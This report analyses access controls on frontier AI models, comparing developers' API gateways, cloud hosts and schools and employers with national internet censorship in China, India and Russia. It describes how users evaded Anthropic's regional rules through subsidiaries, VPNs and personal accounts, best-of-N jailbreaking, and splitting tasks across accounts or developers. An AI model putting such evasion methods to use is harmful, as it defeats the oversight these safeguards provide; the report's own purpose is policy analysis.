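Controls on use apply in every tier. For example, nobody may use the models for extortion or denial-of-service attacks. Classifiers may still block permitted work by mistake. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the highest tier.

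Established firms can more easily provide the evidence Anthropic wants. A security firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A competent firm founded six months ago would not meet the registration requirement. Applicants can also be unsuitable for reasons outside their control, because Anthropic considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

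OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which it launched as Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for the lower tier, Blue, but not for Red. The restrictions depend on the model as well as the user. For example, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but an organisation needs Red to reduce them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Approval for Red also makes an organisation eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, while GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) gives the underlying principle that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

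Even after an administrator enables Daybreak, users of OpenAI's Codex programming app have to switch it on themselves. OpenAI also states that no contract or purchase guarantees access.

The two companies' access policies were further apart at first. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, April 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to only about 40 organisations. By autumn, an independent researcher could apply to either company for access, and both reserved their most permissive settings for organisations.

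### Rules about location and ownership

Anthropic also excludes people and companies because of where they are or who controls them. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in 2025 that the unsupported regions include China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the exclusion to companies controlled from such a region, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms with headquarters there. Anthropic reasoned that governments could compel these companies to share data or help their intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to improve competing models. Residence and ownership still count under the updated policy that took effect on 12 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*.

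An API request doesn't include the user's location or the ownership of the user's company. The gateway can record a network address, but a VPN replaces the user's address with another. Anthropic needs business records to find out who owns a company, and indirect ownership may run through several countries.

Many users got around the rules. A Financial Times investigation, reported in the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, found that staff at large Chinese companies had been using Claude through foreign subsidiaries, cloud services and personal accounts. Ant Financial, for example, gave employees corporate accounts belonging to its Singapore entity. These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but neither American nor Chinese law.

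Anthropic responded by looking for indirect signs of location, such as the time zone set on a user's computer. The time zone doesn't prove where a user is, since a traveller may leave the clock on Beijing time and anyone can change the setting. Some of the detection may also have happened outside the gateway. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* describes reports that Anthropic's programming assistant, which runs on the user's machine, contained hidden code that could flag users in China. An Anthropic employee called the code an experiment to combat account abuse.

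Identity documents provide stronger evidence, and Anthropic may ask for them after it detects access from an unsupported region. In *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, Osawa describes the co-founder of a Beijing start-up who lost access to Claude Code shortly after Anthropic announced its ID policy. The timing suggests the checks served as a regional control, though one case cannot prove it.

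They may also have excluded people whom the rules allow. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints from people who had verified themselves with Russian documents and then lost their accounts. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, and other explanations are possible, such as an earlier connection from Russia. Some holders of Chinese passports reported closures, while others said they could still use Claude. If Anthropic did close accounts because of a passport alone, it overblocked by its own standard, because its published rules concern residence and ownership.

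### How far the gateway resembles a border filter

A border filter and an API gateway are both central points that a small number of operators control, and both handle a lot of traffic. A border filter can affect every foreign service that people in one country use, while a gateway affects one company's service wherever its users are. When Indonesia blocked Grok, people elsewhere could still use it, whereas the order about Fable 5 cut off users worldwide within hours.

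The results from weaker models matter so much because the gateway covers only the developer's own models. Anthropic can make Fable 5 refuse a request, but not GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. A government at the border, by contrast, can block many foreign chatbots with the same blocklist.

The gateway allows much finer control than a border filter. A developer can refuse one question and answer the next, and can apply different rules to two customers who send the same words. The comparison with a border therefore describes central control well but is a poor guide to the errors. Encryption causes much of the overblocking at a border, whereas a developer can read the plain text. The developer's errors come mainly from three things it can't determine from the text and the account record.

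An ID check can't establish who is actually typing, since a session or an API key can pass to someone else afterwards. Developers have therefore begun to control the credential as well as the applicant. Since 1 September 2026 OpenAI has required individual members of its trusted-access programme to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, a cryptographic credential held on a physical device, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported. Members without one return to ordinary access. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting API keys for that tier. These measures make a stolen credential less useful, but they don't prevent an approved user from typing in a request for a friend.

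Purpose is even harder to judge, as the vaccine researcher's question about antibodies showed. Anthropic gives the similar example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose developers started from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In cybersecurity, Anthropic asks in-house attack-testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but like OpenAI, it has to take the customer's word.

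The last problem is that someone can divide work among many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the results, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). If there were 10,000 accounts, each would have averaged about 1,600 exchanges, which a busy programmer might also reach, so a usage limit on each account would have achieved little. Anthropic could find the pattern only by comparing accounts, and the 30-day record makes such comparisons easier.

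That method can use only the company's own data. If someone gives one harmless-looking part of a task to Claude and the next to ChatGPT, each developer has only half the evidence. A developer can also lack evidence about its own model's use when some customers reach the model through a cloud host, because the host may not share their prompts.

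## Internet providers and cloud hosts

A cloud host that offers Claude has to apply Anthropic's rules. Internet providers have been in a similar position for much longer, because governments order them to block sites they may not object to themselves. In both cases a company enforces someone else's rules on its own customers, and it may enforce them carelessly or lose business by enforcing them well.

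### Why censors use internet providers

A government can easily list the internet providers in its territory and usually has clear legal authority over them, as Hall and colleagues point out. Each provider also handles all of its customers' traffic, including the domestic traffic that a border filter misses.

Providers also know who their subscribers are, and Russia uses this for surveillance. Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) describes a system called SORM, under which telecoms operators must store the records and contents of communications for years and give them to the security services on demand.

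A government can block websites by sending providers a list to enforce or by putting its own equipment inside their networks. India sends lists. Russia also sent lists until 2019, then switched to using its own equipment.

### India's uneven blocklists

Indian internet providers' licences require them to block sites the government identifies. The rules don't prescribe a method, and providers have to keep many of the orders secret. For *How India Censors the Web*, Singh, Grover and Bansal (2019) collected 4,379 potentially blocked sites from court orders, leaked and published government orders, and user reports, then tried to reach them through six providers that together served nearly 99% of Indian subscribers. The providers used different techniques and blocked different sets of sites. Jio, which had about half the country's users, blocked sites by reading their names from the SNI field,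 a method nobody had previously documented in India.

Karan Saini, an independent security researcher, later tested far more sites with a simpler method. Over many months in 2025, Saini looked up 294 million domains on the DNS servers of six Indian providers. The Internet Governance Project's *India's crude internet censorship regime* (2026) reports that at least one provider blocked 43,083 of the domains, but all six blocked only 1,414 of those, or about 3%.

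That figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, because a DNS test misses sites that a provider blocks by other means. It could miss many of them. The IETF's *Online censorship in India, Pakistan and Indonesia* (2024) reports filtering of unencrypted web requests in 64 of 71 Indian networks, but signs of DNS blocking in only 10. The blocklists still varied in length, with most networks blocking between 5,000 and 7,000 sites and smaller ones between 3,000 and 5,000.

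Providers appear to take some orders more seriously than others. Saini found that they agreed much more on blocking sites about terrorism than on blocking piracy, pornography and gambling sites, which made up most of the blocked domains. They agreed completely on blocking the Chinese social network Weibo and The Kashmir Walla, a publication based in Srinagar. Some providers also kept blocking sites after the government had ordered them unblocked, and nobody penalised them for it. A determined user can therefore reach many forbidden sites by changing provider, while customers of a careless provider lose access to sites that no current order covers.

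### Russia before 2019

Since November 2012, Russian providers have had to block sites on a list maintained by Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator. At first, each provider chose how to block them. For *Decentralized Control*, Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues obtained five leaked copies of the list. The April 2019 copy contained 132,798 domains and 324,695 IP addresses, which the team tested from 408 networks that held about 65% of Russia's address space.

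Researchers studying Russian censorship had expected uniform blocking to be too difficult across so many private companies. Network operators are slow to act together even on urgent matters. After the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious security flaw, the share of top sites that were vulnerable took three months to fall from nearly 12% to 3%, even though security researchers had contacted administrators directly. Yet Russia's home internet providers all blocked a large volume of sites, using cheap equipment and various methods. Data centres varied in how much they blocked and how they did it.

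Russia may have achieved more consistency than India because its providers worked from a single register, while Indian providers receive separate orders from the government and the courts. The variety of methods helped the censor in one respect, because a circumvention tool that worked for one customer might fail for a neighbour with a different provider.

When Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, Telegram kept changing its IP addresses and used servers at large international cloud companies. Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, blocked millions of addresses belonging to Amazon, Hetzner and others. This cut off unrelated services but failed to stop Telegram, and the regulator eventually gave up.

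### The state's own boxes

In 2019 Russia passed a law that requires telecoms operators to install filtering equipment supplied by the state, known by its Russian initials as TSPU ("technical means of countering threats"). Roskomnadzor controls the equipment, and the operators cannot change its settings. Traffic passes through the equipment itself, whereas China's border devices can inspect a copy of the traffic.

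In *TSPU*, Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out how widely Russia had installed the boxes, but without asking Russians to visit forbidden sites. They used a quirk in how the boxes handle fragments, the pieces a network may split a packet into.

1. A TSPU box collects the fragments of a packet before passing them on. It accepts up to 45 and discards them all if there are more. That limit is unusual: Linux normally accepts 64, Cisco equipment 24 and Juniper equipment 250. Fewer than 1% of a million randomly chosen American machines had a similar limit.
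2. The team sent harmless connection requests to Russian endpoints, meaning a numeric address plus a port. They split one request into 45 fragments and another into 46. If an endpoint answered only the first, there was probably a box on the way.
3. To locate the box, they used the hop limit, the number of network devices a packet may pass through before one of them drops it. The box gives every fragment the hop limit of the first. The team sent a first fragment with a high limit and a second with a low one, then raised the second until the endpoint answered. At that value the second fragment had just reached the box.

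In April 2022, researchers tested 4,005,138 endpoints in Russia and found filtering boxes in front of 1,013,600 of them, in 650 networks. About 70% of the endpoints behind a box were at most two hops from it. Russia had put its filters close to users, whereas China's are mostly near the border. A connection between two homes in Russia is therefore much more likely to pass through a filter than one between two homes in China.

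A quarter of the tested endpoints were behind a box, but the share of Russians who faced the filter may have been higher. Many endpoints were probably servers in data centres, which the boxes didn't seem to filter. The test also missed boxes that handled only outgoing traffic and boxes behind equipment that lets many customers share one address, which is where Roskomnadzor recommends installing them. Only about 13% of the networks showed signs of a box, but the share was over 75% among the 85 networks with at least 5,000 tested endpoints.

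Xue and colleagues also compared the boxes with the providers' own filters. They used three home internet connections, in St Petersburg, Moscow and Krasnoyarsk, to test 10,000 domains that Roskomnadzor had added to its register since the start of 2022. The boxes blocked the same 9,655 domains at all three providers. Two of the providers, Rostelecom and OBIT, blocked only 1,302 and 3,943 with their own DNS filters. Ramesh and colleagues had found heavy blocking of the older list, so the providers may mainly have been slow to update their filters. They may also have made less effort once the state's boxes were blocking the same sites. The boxes also blocked some sites that weren't on the register, including Google services and news sites.

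### Gaps in Russia's filters in 2026

Russia finished the mass installation of TSPU filtering boxes by 2023, according to Re: Russia. But when a box is overloaded, it switches to a bypass mode and lets traffic through unfiltered. Free Russia Forum's *Russia's Ministry of Digital Development plans to expand the capacity of its filtering equipment* (2026) reports that this happened on the night of 22–23 March, when new filtering rules overloaded the system and many blocked sites became accessible.

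The ministry plans to increase filtering capacity two and a half times by 2030, to 954 terabits per second. That implies a current capacity of around 380, more than ten times the average traffic of about 30 in 2024. This suggests that the shortage is at particular boxes or at peak times, or that complex rules use up much of the nominal capacity. Russia now plans to spend nearly 60 billion roubles on filtering over three years, up from the 32 billion planned for the same years two years earlier, according to Meduza's *Russia to double spending on internet traffic blocking and filtering* (2026).

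Providers sometimes route traffic around the filtering boxes. Roskomnadzor's monitoring centre checks for this by opening a blocked site, typically YouTube, through the provider's network. If the site loads and the box has no record of the connection, the centre reports the provider. Courts imposed fines for 28 violations of the filtering rules between October 2025 and March 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kremlin to use taxes to take control of RuNet*. Mediazona could not establish why providers had let traffic through, but suggests technical mistakes, negligence or a wish to keep customers happy.

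Russia increasingly uses an allowlist on mobile networks. During mobile internet shutdowns, users can reach only approved services such as state media, banks and the state messenger. Meduza's *Kommersant: Only one-third of mobile internet traffic in central Russia was unrestricted* (2026) reports the network company Vigo's finding that only 30.5% of mobile sessions in Russia's Central Federal District were unrestricted in July 2026, while more than 60% were in allowlist mode. A censor using an allowlist doesn't have to recognise each forbidden service, but also blocks every harmless site that nobody has approved.

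VPNs remain the main difficulty, and Russia has begun to tackle them through hosting companies. Meduza's *Russia still hasn't found an effective way to curb VPNs* describes a proposal from October 2026 to send all foreign traffic through TSPU boxes and cap how much of it each person may use. VPN servers are usually abroad, so even a VPN user's visits to Russian sites count as foreign traffic. VPN companies could avoid the cap by renting servers in Russia, but in the summer the government banned Russian hosting companies from serving them. It also plans a register of violators, who would be unable to sign a contract with any Russian host for a year.

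### Who does what on the three big clouds

A developer has much more power over cloud hosts than a government usually has over foreign websites, because the developer can decline to supply the model. Anthropic offers Fable 5 and its successors through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same rules to these models on all three platforms, and its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the details for each.

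| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose classifiers check requests as they arrive | Anthropic's; Amazon may add its own | Anthropic's | Anthropic's |
| How long prompts and answers are kept by default | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Storage | Amazon's systems | Google's systems | Customer turns on retention for an Azure subscription |
| Who may read flagged prompts | Amazon's reviewers | A small group of approved reviewers | A small group of approved reviewers |

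Anthropic's policy leaves open whether the reviewers on Google Cloud and Foundry work for Anthropic or for the host. A prompt on any platform may stay in storage for longer than 30 days if it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires it. Eligible customers on all three clouds can temporarily opt out of retention, but the classifiers still check their requests.

The classifiers resemble Russia's boxes more than India's blocklists, because Anthropic applies them to all traffic and a customer cannot avoid them by moving from Amazon to Google. But Roskomnadzor runs its boxes remotely, whereas Anthropic may not have access to the machines that run its classifiers. At least before Fable 5, Amazon ran each developer's models in accounts the developer could not access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

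Later review depends more on the host, just as blocking in India depends on the internet provider. On Bedrock, AWS may run automated checks against both its own policies and the developer's.

More than one company can cut off access. The host controls the customer's cloud account, and Anthropic's enforcement systems cover cloud traffic. Anthropic may also withdraw a customer's exemption from retention if it finds misuse.

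Withdrawing a model from everyone also takes cooperation from cloud hosts. During the suspension of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had to ask Amazon to revoke access on Bedrock. When the suspension ended, Anthropic restored access on its own services before access returned on the three cloud platforms.

### Confidentiality against inspection

Many companies chose Bedrock because Amazon promised not to store their prompts or share them with the model's developer. A bank or hospital could use a model without adding the developer to the list of companies that handle its data.

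Anthropic also wanted to look for patterns across many requests, which conflicted with that promise. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt, hoping one will get through. Each version may look like an ordinary refused request on its own, but the method is apparent when the versions are viewed together.

At launch in June 2026, customers could therefore use Fable 5 on Bedrock only if they agreed to send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have staff review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) collected objections. One German user called the condition a "deal breaker". Another customer had health data that it could legally share with Amazon under an existing contract but not with Anthropic. European companies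 also had reason to worry that American authorities could demand the stored data. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that after the change Bedrock amounted to Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

Amazon's own staff now do the review. AWS states that sharing content with a developer is "not supported today", even for customers who had switched on the old setting. This protects customers from having a second company read their prompts, but it also stops Anthropic from comparing accounts on Bedrock with those on its own platform.

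The next stage moves the review to the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the planned option for customers to store their own records. Anthropic designed this option with more than 100 companies and expected to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, then send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

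This works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a bank's credentials, the bank wants to know and can tell from its own records which employee's access the thief used. It works less well when the customer is responsible, because the warning goes to the people misusing the model. Anthropic's real-time classifiers would still check their requests, but nobody outside the customer's organization might review the longer pattern of use. Much therefore depends on how carefully Anthropic and the hosts choose which customers qualify.

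### Checking who rents the computers

A company can also rent machines from a cloud host and run a model of its choice on them. Users then reach the model without passing a developer's account check or classifier. Several researchers have proposed that hosts verify these customers.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023) propose that the US government require hosts to identify customers who use enough computing power to develop a frontier model, to keep records and to report high-risk cases. They borrow the idea from banking, where banks have to establish who their clients are. They prefer this to relying only on limits on chip sales, because a host can measure how much computing power a customer uses and cut it off at any time, whereas a seller cannot easily take back a chip.

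Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) developed the proposal in *Governing Through the Cloud*, arguing that hosts could secure the systems they run, keep records for regulators, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. Hosts could do much of this without reading customers' data. They can use information they already have, such as billing records and patterns of machine use, to estimate whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing the training has used.

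A rough calculation shows how. If a customer rents n chips for t seconds, each capable of r operations per second, and keeps them busy for a fraction u of their capacity, the total computing is

C = n × r × u × t

The host knows how many chips a customer rents, how fast they are and how long the rental lasts, so to calculate the total number of operations it has to estimate only how much of the chips' capacity the customer uses. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second and uses 40% of their capacity. The customer would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order on AI, after about 290 days. A host could hardly overlook a rental of that size, although a customer could try to hide it by dividing the work among several hosts.

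In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines. It would require American cloud companies, and foreign firms that resell their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from the 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Congress has begun to address a related gap in the export rules, which were written mainly for the shipment of chips and apply less clearly to someone who uses them from abroad over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use. A host that needed a licence to serve some foreign customers would have to find out who its customers were, and perhaps who owned them.

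### What cloud hosts miss

Customer checks aimed at large training runs do little to stop people from misusing a finished model. A language model performs roughly two operations per active parameter to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 100 billion active parameters would therefore need about 2 × 10^20 operations to produce a billion tokens, or one 500,000th of the 10^26 threshold. A criminal could run an open-weight model for months without renting enough computing to attract attention.

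A host could verify every customer, however small, but it would have to check many ordinary businesses and students to find a few criminals. It would still know only who had rented the machine. To find out what the model was doing, it would have to inspect the customer's data, and many customers rent their own machines to avoid such inspection.

Amazon goes further when the customer builds on Amazon's own models. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* covers customised versions of its Nova models. If automated checks find a possible violation, Amazon may ask how the customer is using the service and may suspend a customer who doesn't answer or comply. An open-weight model from another company may have no developer who can insist on checks like these.

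Controls are also harder to apply at small and foreign hosts. In India, smaller networks blocked fewer sites, and a small cloud company may have few staff to review accounts. National law may not reach a foreign host, which is why Egan and Heim want other countries to adopt compatible rules. Russia's ban on hosting VPNs likewise binds only Russian companies.

Customers can also switch cloud hosts more easily than most households can switch internet providers. They can use several at once, which scatters the evidence, as dividing a task between two developers does. Someone who uses Claude through both Amazon and Google will face the same real-time classifiers on each, but the records will be in two places.

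## Schools, employers and enterprise customers

Schools and employers control access for far fewer people than a border filter or a cloud host does, but they know who those people are. A company that uses Claude through both Amazon and Google can also keep its usage records in one place by routing staff requests through its own gateway first.

### How an institution filters

Institutions often filter for their own purposes. Hall and colleagues give the example of schools that want to foster a particular moral outlook in children.

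A school runs its own network, so it can block sites by name, as an internet provider does. It often owns the students' laptops too, and can install filtering software that keeps working at home. Hall and colleagues consider such software a poor tool for national censors, because it is hard to install on every device and easy to get round. They make an exception for devices set up in advance for students or employees, if the software is difficult to reconfigure.

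Owning the device also lets an institution read encrypted traffic:

1. The IT department adds the institution's own certificate authority to the list of authorities that each laptop trusts.
2. When a student opens an encrypted page, the filter intercepts the connection and presents a certificate that it has just made in the website's name.
3. The laptop accepts the certificate because it trusts the school's authority.
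4. The filter decrypts the request, checks it, and passes it to the real site over a second encrypted connection.

The school can then block a single page, which the Great Firewall cannot do on an encrypted site. It could also read a prompt that a student types into a chatbot. This doesn't work on a visitor's phone, which doesn't trust the school's certificate authority and will show a warning or refuse to connect. On such devices, the filter has to use the site's name.

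Institutions can also forbid things that their equipment cannot block, because they can punish people. A school can take away a laptop, and an employer can dismiss someone.

### What school filters block by mistake

American schools that want federal subsidies for internet access must keep obscene images from children. Nearly all of them use a filter, according to The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025). Districts usually buy the filter from a company that sorts websites into categories, then choose which categories to block. The companies treat the contents of each category as a trade secret, as The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed to Block Porn* (2024) explains, so a district often doesn't know exactly what it has blocked.

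*See No Evil* (2002), from the health research foundation KFF, tested the filters that schools and libraries used most at the time. NetFamilyNews' *Calibrated Internet filtering* (2002) gives the results for the loosest and strictest settings.

| Type of site | Blocked at the loosest setting | Blocked at the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 87% | 91% |
| Health information | 1.4% | 25% |
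| Safe sex | 9% | 50% |

The strictest filter setting blocked four more of every 100 pornographic sites than the loosest, but also about 24 more of every 100 health sites. Yet only one in 20 school districts and library systems with filters used the loosest setting, according to California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds*. Administrators may have expected more trouble from a parent whose child saw pornography than from a student who couldn't open a page about contraception.

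Filters have changed since 2002, so those percentages no longer apply, but overblocking is still common. For *Out of Step*, Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel (2025) surveyed American teachers, parents and high school students on behalf of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. About 70% of both students and teachers at schools with filters said the filter had blocked something students needed for an assignment. Nearly half the students said filtering had interfered with an assignment at least three times in the past school year. In one Spanish class in California, the filter blocked every link the teacher had chosen from the broadcaster Telemundo.

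Blocking records are harder to interpret than they look. The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024) found blocks on sex education and on support sites for LGBTQ+ teenagers in records from 16 districts. The records also listed the Merriam-Webster dictionary and the federal Centers for Disease Control, but officials said those blocks applied only to guests on the network, who got stricter settings than the district's own students.

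### The bans in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI. New York City's one-year ban covers nearly 600,000 children, from classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). It applies to any software in which students themselves use generative AI. The city also forbids companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, in every grade.

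The Los Angeles school district barred all its students from using generative AI on district devices for the school year. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) estimates the number of students at about 378,000. K-12 Dive reported that students aged 13 or over could previously use approved tools after completing lessons on digital citizenship. Administrators made the change on their own authority, and school board members learned of it at a committee meeting. Teachers in Los Angeles and New York may still use AI, though New York forbids them to use it for grading.

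New York's exceptions show how specific an institution's rules can be. Up to 50,000 high school students may use one of five approved products, in no more than five classes per school and with a trained teacher supervising. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* also exempts assistive technology in a disabled student's education plan and allows some AI tools in career courses. An AI developer could hardly apply these rules by itself, because it doesn't know which students have such a plan or whether a teacher is in the room.

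#### AI inside other software

Both districts had blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and softened their position within months. New York's first ban covered only that one service on the district's devices and networks. Now generative AI is also part of products that schools want to keep. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) gives the examples of presentation software, translation tools and Google Search, which puts an AI summary above its results by default. Blocking Google's address would remove the search engine along with the summary. Los Angeles instead told students not to interact with the summary, although they can still read it.

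New York is using its power as a customer. It will turn off the AI features in 38 products it had already approved and drop any product whose AI it cannot turn off, according to *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* (Ross, 2026). Turning off features is more precise than blocking a site by name, but the software's maker has to provide a way to do it. Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, told Klein to expect "weird, unexpected edge cases" in which nobody is sure whether a tool is covered.

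#### On a student's own phone

Laird and colleagues point out that schools can filter through the device, the network or the account. What a school can do about a chatbot therefore depends on which of the three it owns.

| How the student connects | What the school can do |
|---|---|
| School laptop at school | Block sites, read encrypted traffic and restrict the account |
| School laptop at home | Much the same, if the filtering software is on the laptop |
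| Own phone on school Wi-Fi | Block the chatbot by name, but usually not read the prompt |
| Own phone on another network, school account | Restrict or record what the account does |
| Own phone on another network, personal account | Set a rule, but not enforce it technically |

Los Angeles had no policy on the last three cases when it announced its ban. Blume (2026) reports in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that the district can track a student who uses AI on a personal device while logged into a school account. If the student logs out and opens ChatGPT at home, the ban does not cover that use and the district cannot see it.

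In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 62% of students said they had used a workaround to get past filters, and 75% of teachers said their students had. The student who described the Spanish class does her homework on her own laptop, away from the school's Wi-Fi, whenever she can. A student whose only computer belongs to the school can't do this, so the same ban may restrict poorer students more than richer ones.

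The districts may still get much of what they want. New York's stated aim is to protect how children learn in class, which doesn't require controlling their phones at home. A ban meant to keep a dangerous capability from a determined person would also need to cover the last row of the table.

### What an employer can control

A company that buys AI for its staff has many of the same powers as a school. It also gets an administrator's account from the AI supplier, with settings that typically include the following:

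- Single sign-on lets employees log in to the AI service with their ordinary work account. When someone leaves the company and the IT department closes that account, the person loses the AI service too.
- Roles give different groups different permissions. A hospital could give its security engineers a model that helps with penetration testing and give everyone else an ordinary one.
- A list of approved models keeps staff from sending work to a model that the company hasn't assessed.
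- Logs record who used the service and when, and sometimes the prompts and answers.
- Retention settings determine how long those records last. Deleting them quickly protects confidential material but leaves less evidence if something goes wrong.

The company enforces these rules with tools that the developer or cloud host built, and that supplier may limit the company's choices. Anthropic, for example, sets a retention period for Fable prompts.

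Logs are also less useful when an internal tool sends everyone's requests with a single API key. The company can then identify who made a request only if the tool keeps its own record.

#### Personal accounts at work

None of these settings apply when an employee pastes company documents into a personal account. The developer receives the request but sees a private customer with no obvious connection to an employer.

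Some staff at the Chinese companies that the Financial Times investigated used personal accounts to get round Anthropic's regional rules, but that doesn't show how common such accounts are in ordinary workplaces. Employees have more to lose than students if they are caught, but they also have deadlines, and a personal account may offer a better model than the approved one.

An employer can block personal accounts on its own equipment without blocking the AI service. Its filter decrypts each request, adds a line naming the organisation whose accounts the employer permits, and sends the request on. The service then refuses any other account. Google and Microsoft have long offered this for their business software. This method requires the service provider's cooperation and the employer's certificate on the device, so it doesn't block personal accounts on an employee's own phone on a mobile network.

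### Knowing who the users are

Employers are useful to AI developers mainly because they already have information about their staff that developers struggle to collect. A company has met most of its staff, pays them, and knows their jobs. In the United States, it must also examine every new employee's documents to confirm permission to work.

Suppose an American company has 1,000 employees with access to Fable 5, of whom 150 are foreign nationals. In June, Anthropic could not tell which employees were foreign nationals, so it cut off all 1,000. The employer could have removed only the 150 from the list of permitted users. If its records were right, overblocking (F \ T) would have fallen from 850 people to none.

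That calculation assumes that every request comes from someone who has logged in. Greenberg Traurig, the law firm that advised companies to consider nationality checks, warned that many requests do not. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". A foreign employee who never opens Claude might still cause one by using a sales platform or programming tool that sends requests to a controlled model in the background.

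The firm therefore recommended that companies find every tool and automated process that could reach such a model, and work out which foreign staff, contractors and affiliates use them. They should also check indirect routes, such as a setting that automatically adopts the newest model, or a supplier that keeps sending requests to a suspended one. They should record when they cut off access and which model they used instead.

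This could be a lot of work for a large company, and asking about nationality is awkward. Employment law also limits how employers may treat staff differently because of citizenship. A cautious company might find it easier to exclude every foreign employee from every advanced model, or to stop using the model. School districts face a similar imbalance, because they can lose a subsidy for filtering too little, but the subsidy rules don't penalise them for filtering too much.

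### Mythos 5 and the list of approved organisations

A developer and a government both chose the users of Mythos 5 by institution. The security partners that first received it belong to Project Glasswing, a programme in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to powerful models for defensive work.

The export control order of 12 June applied regardless of that selection, and every partner lost access. On 26 June the government approved the model's return to a set of organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 came back five days later.

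So the version with fewer safeguards returned before the one Anthropic had designed for general use. This order makes sense if the government trusted a short list of users more than it trusted a classifier. Officials can review 100 organisations, each with a legal address and something to lose, but not the millions of people who might sign up for a public model.

The approval was also easier for Anthropic to apply, because it depended on whether an organisation was on a list. The June order depended on each user's nationality, which the company couldn't check quickly. Anthropic did not say whether foreign employees of the approved organisations could use the model. If they could, the allowlist was looser than the original order in that respect. If not, the employers had to check nationality themselves.

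An allowlist blocks every legitimate user who isn't on it. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls on 30 June, it was still working with the government to restore access for Glasswing's other partners, including those abroad. Anthropic had already judged those partners trustworthy, and their defensive work had stopped for reasons unrelated to their conduct. On 1 July, Anthropic announced that access to both models was restored.

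### Insiders, incentives and outsiders

Approving an organisation doesn't make everyone who works there trustworthy. A dishonest engineer at a Glasswing partner would have a legitimate login and a plausible reason to ask about software flaws. Mythos 5's own safeguards would also block fewer of the engineer's requests.

The employer is still better placed than the developer to notice misuse, because it can compare the engineer's requests with the systems the engineer is supposed to be testing. Developers can reduce the number of people to watch, as Anthropic does by limiting Red Team Access to 75 users per organisation. But these measures work partly by deterrence, and they may come too late if someone copies a working exploit and resigns.

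Employers may also prefer not to report what they find. A company that tells Anthropic about an employee's misuse risks bad publicity and might lose its own access to the model. The company also has less reason to act when it isn't the victim, as with the reviews that Anthropic plans to leave to customers.

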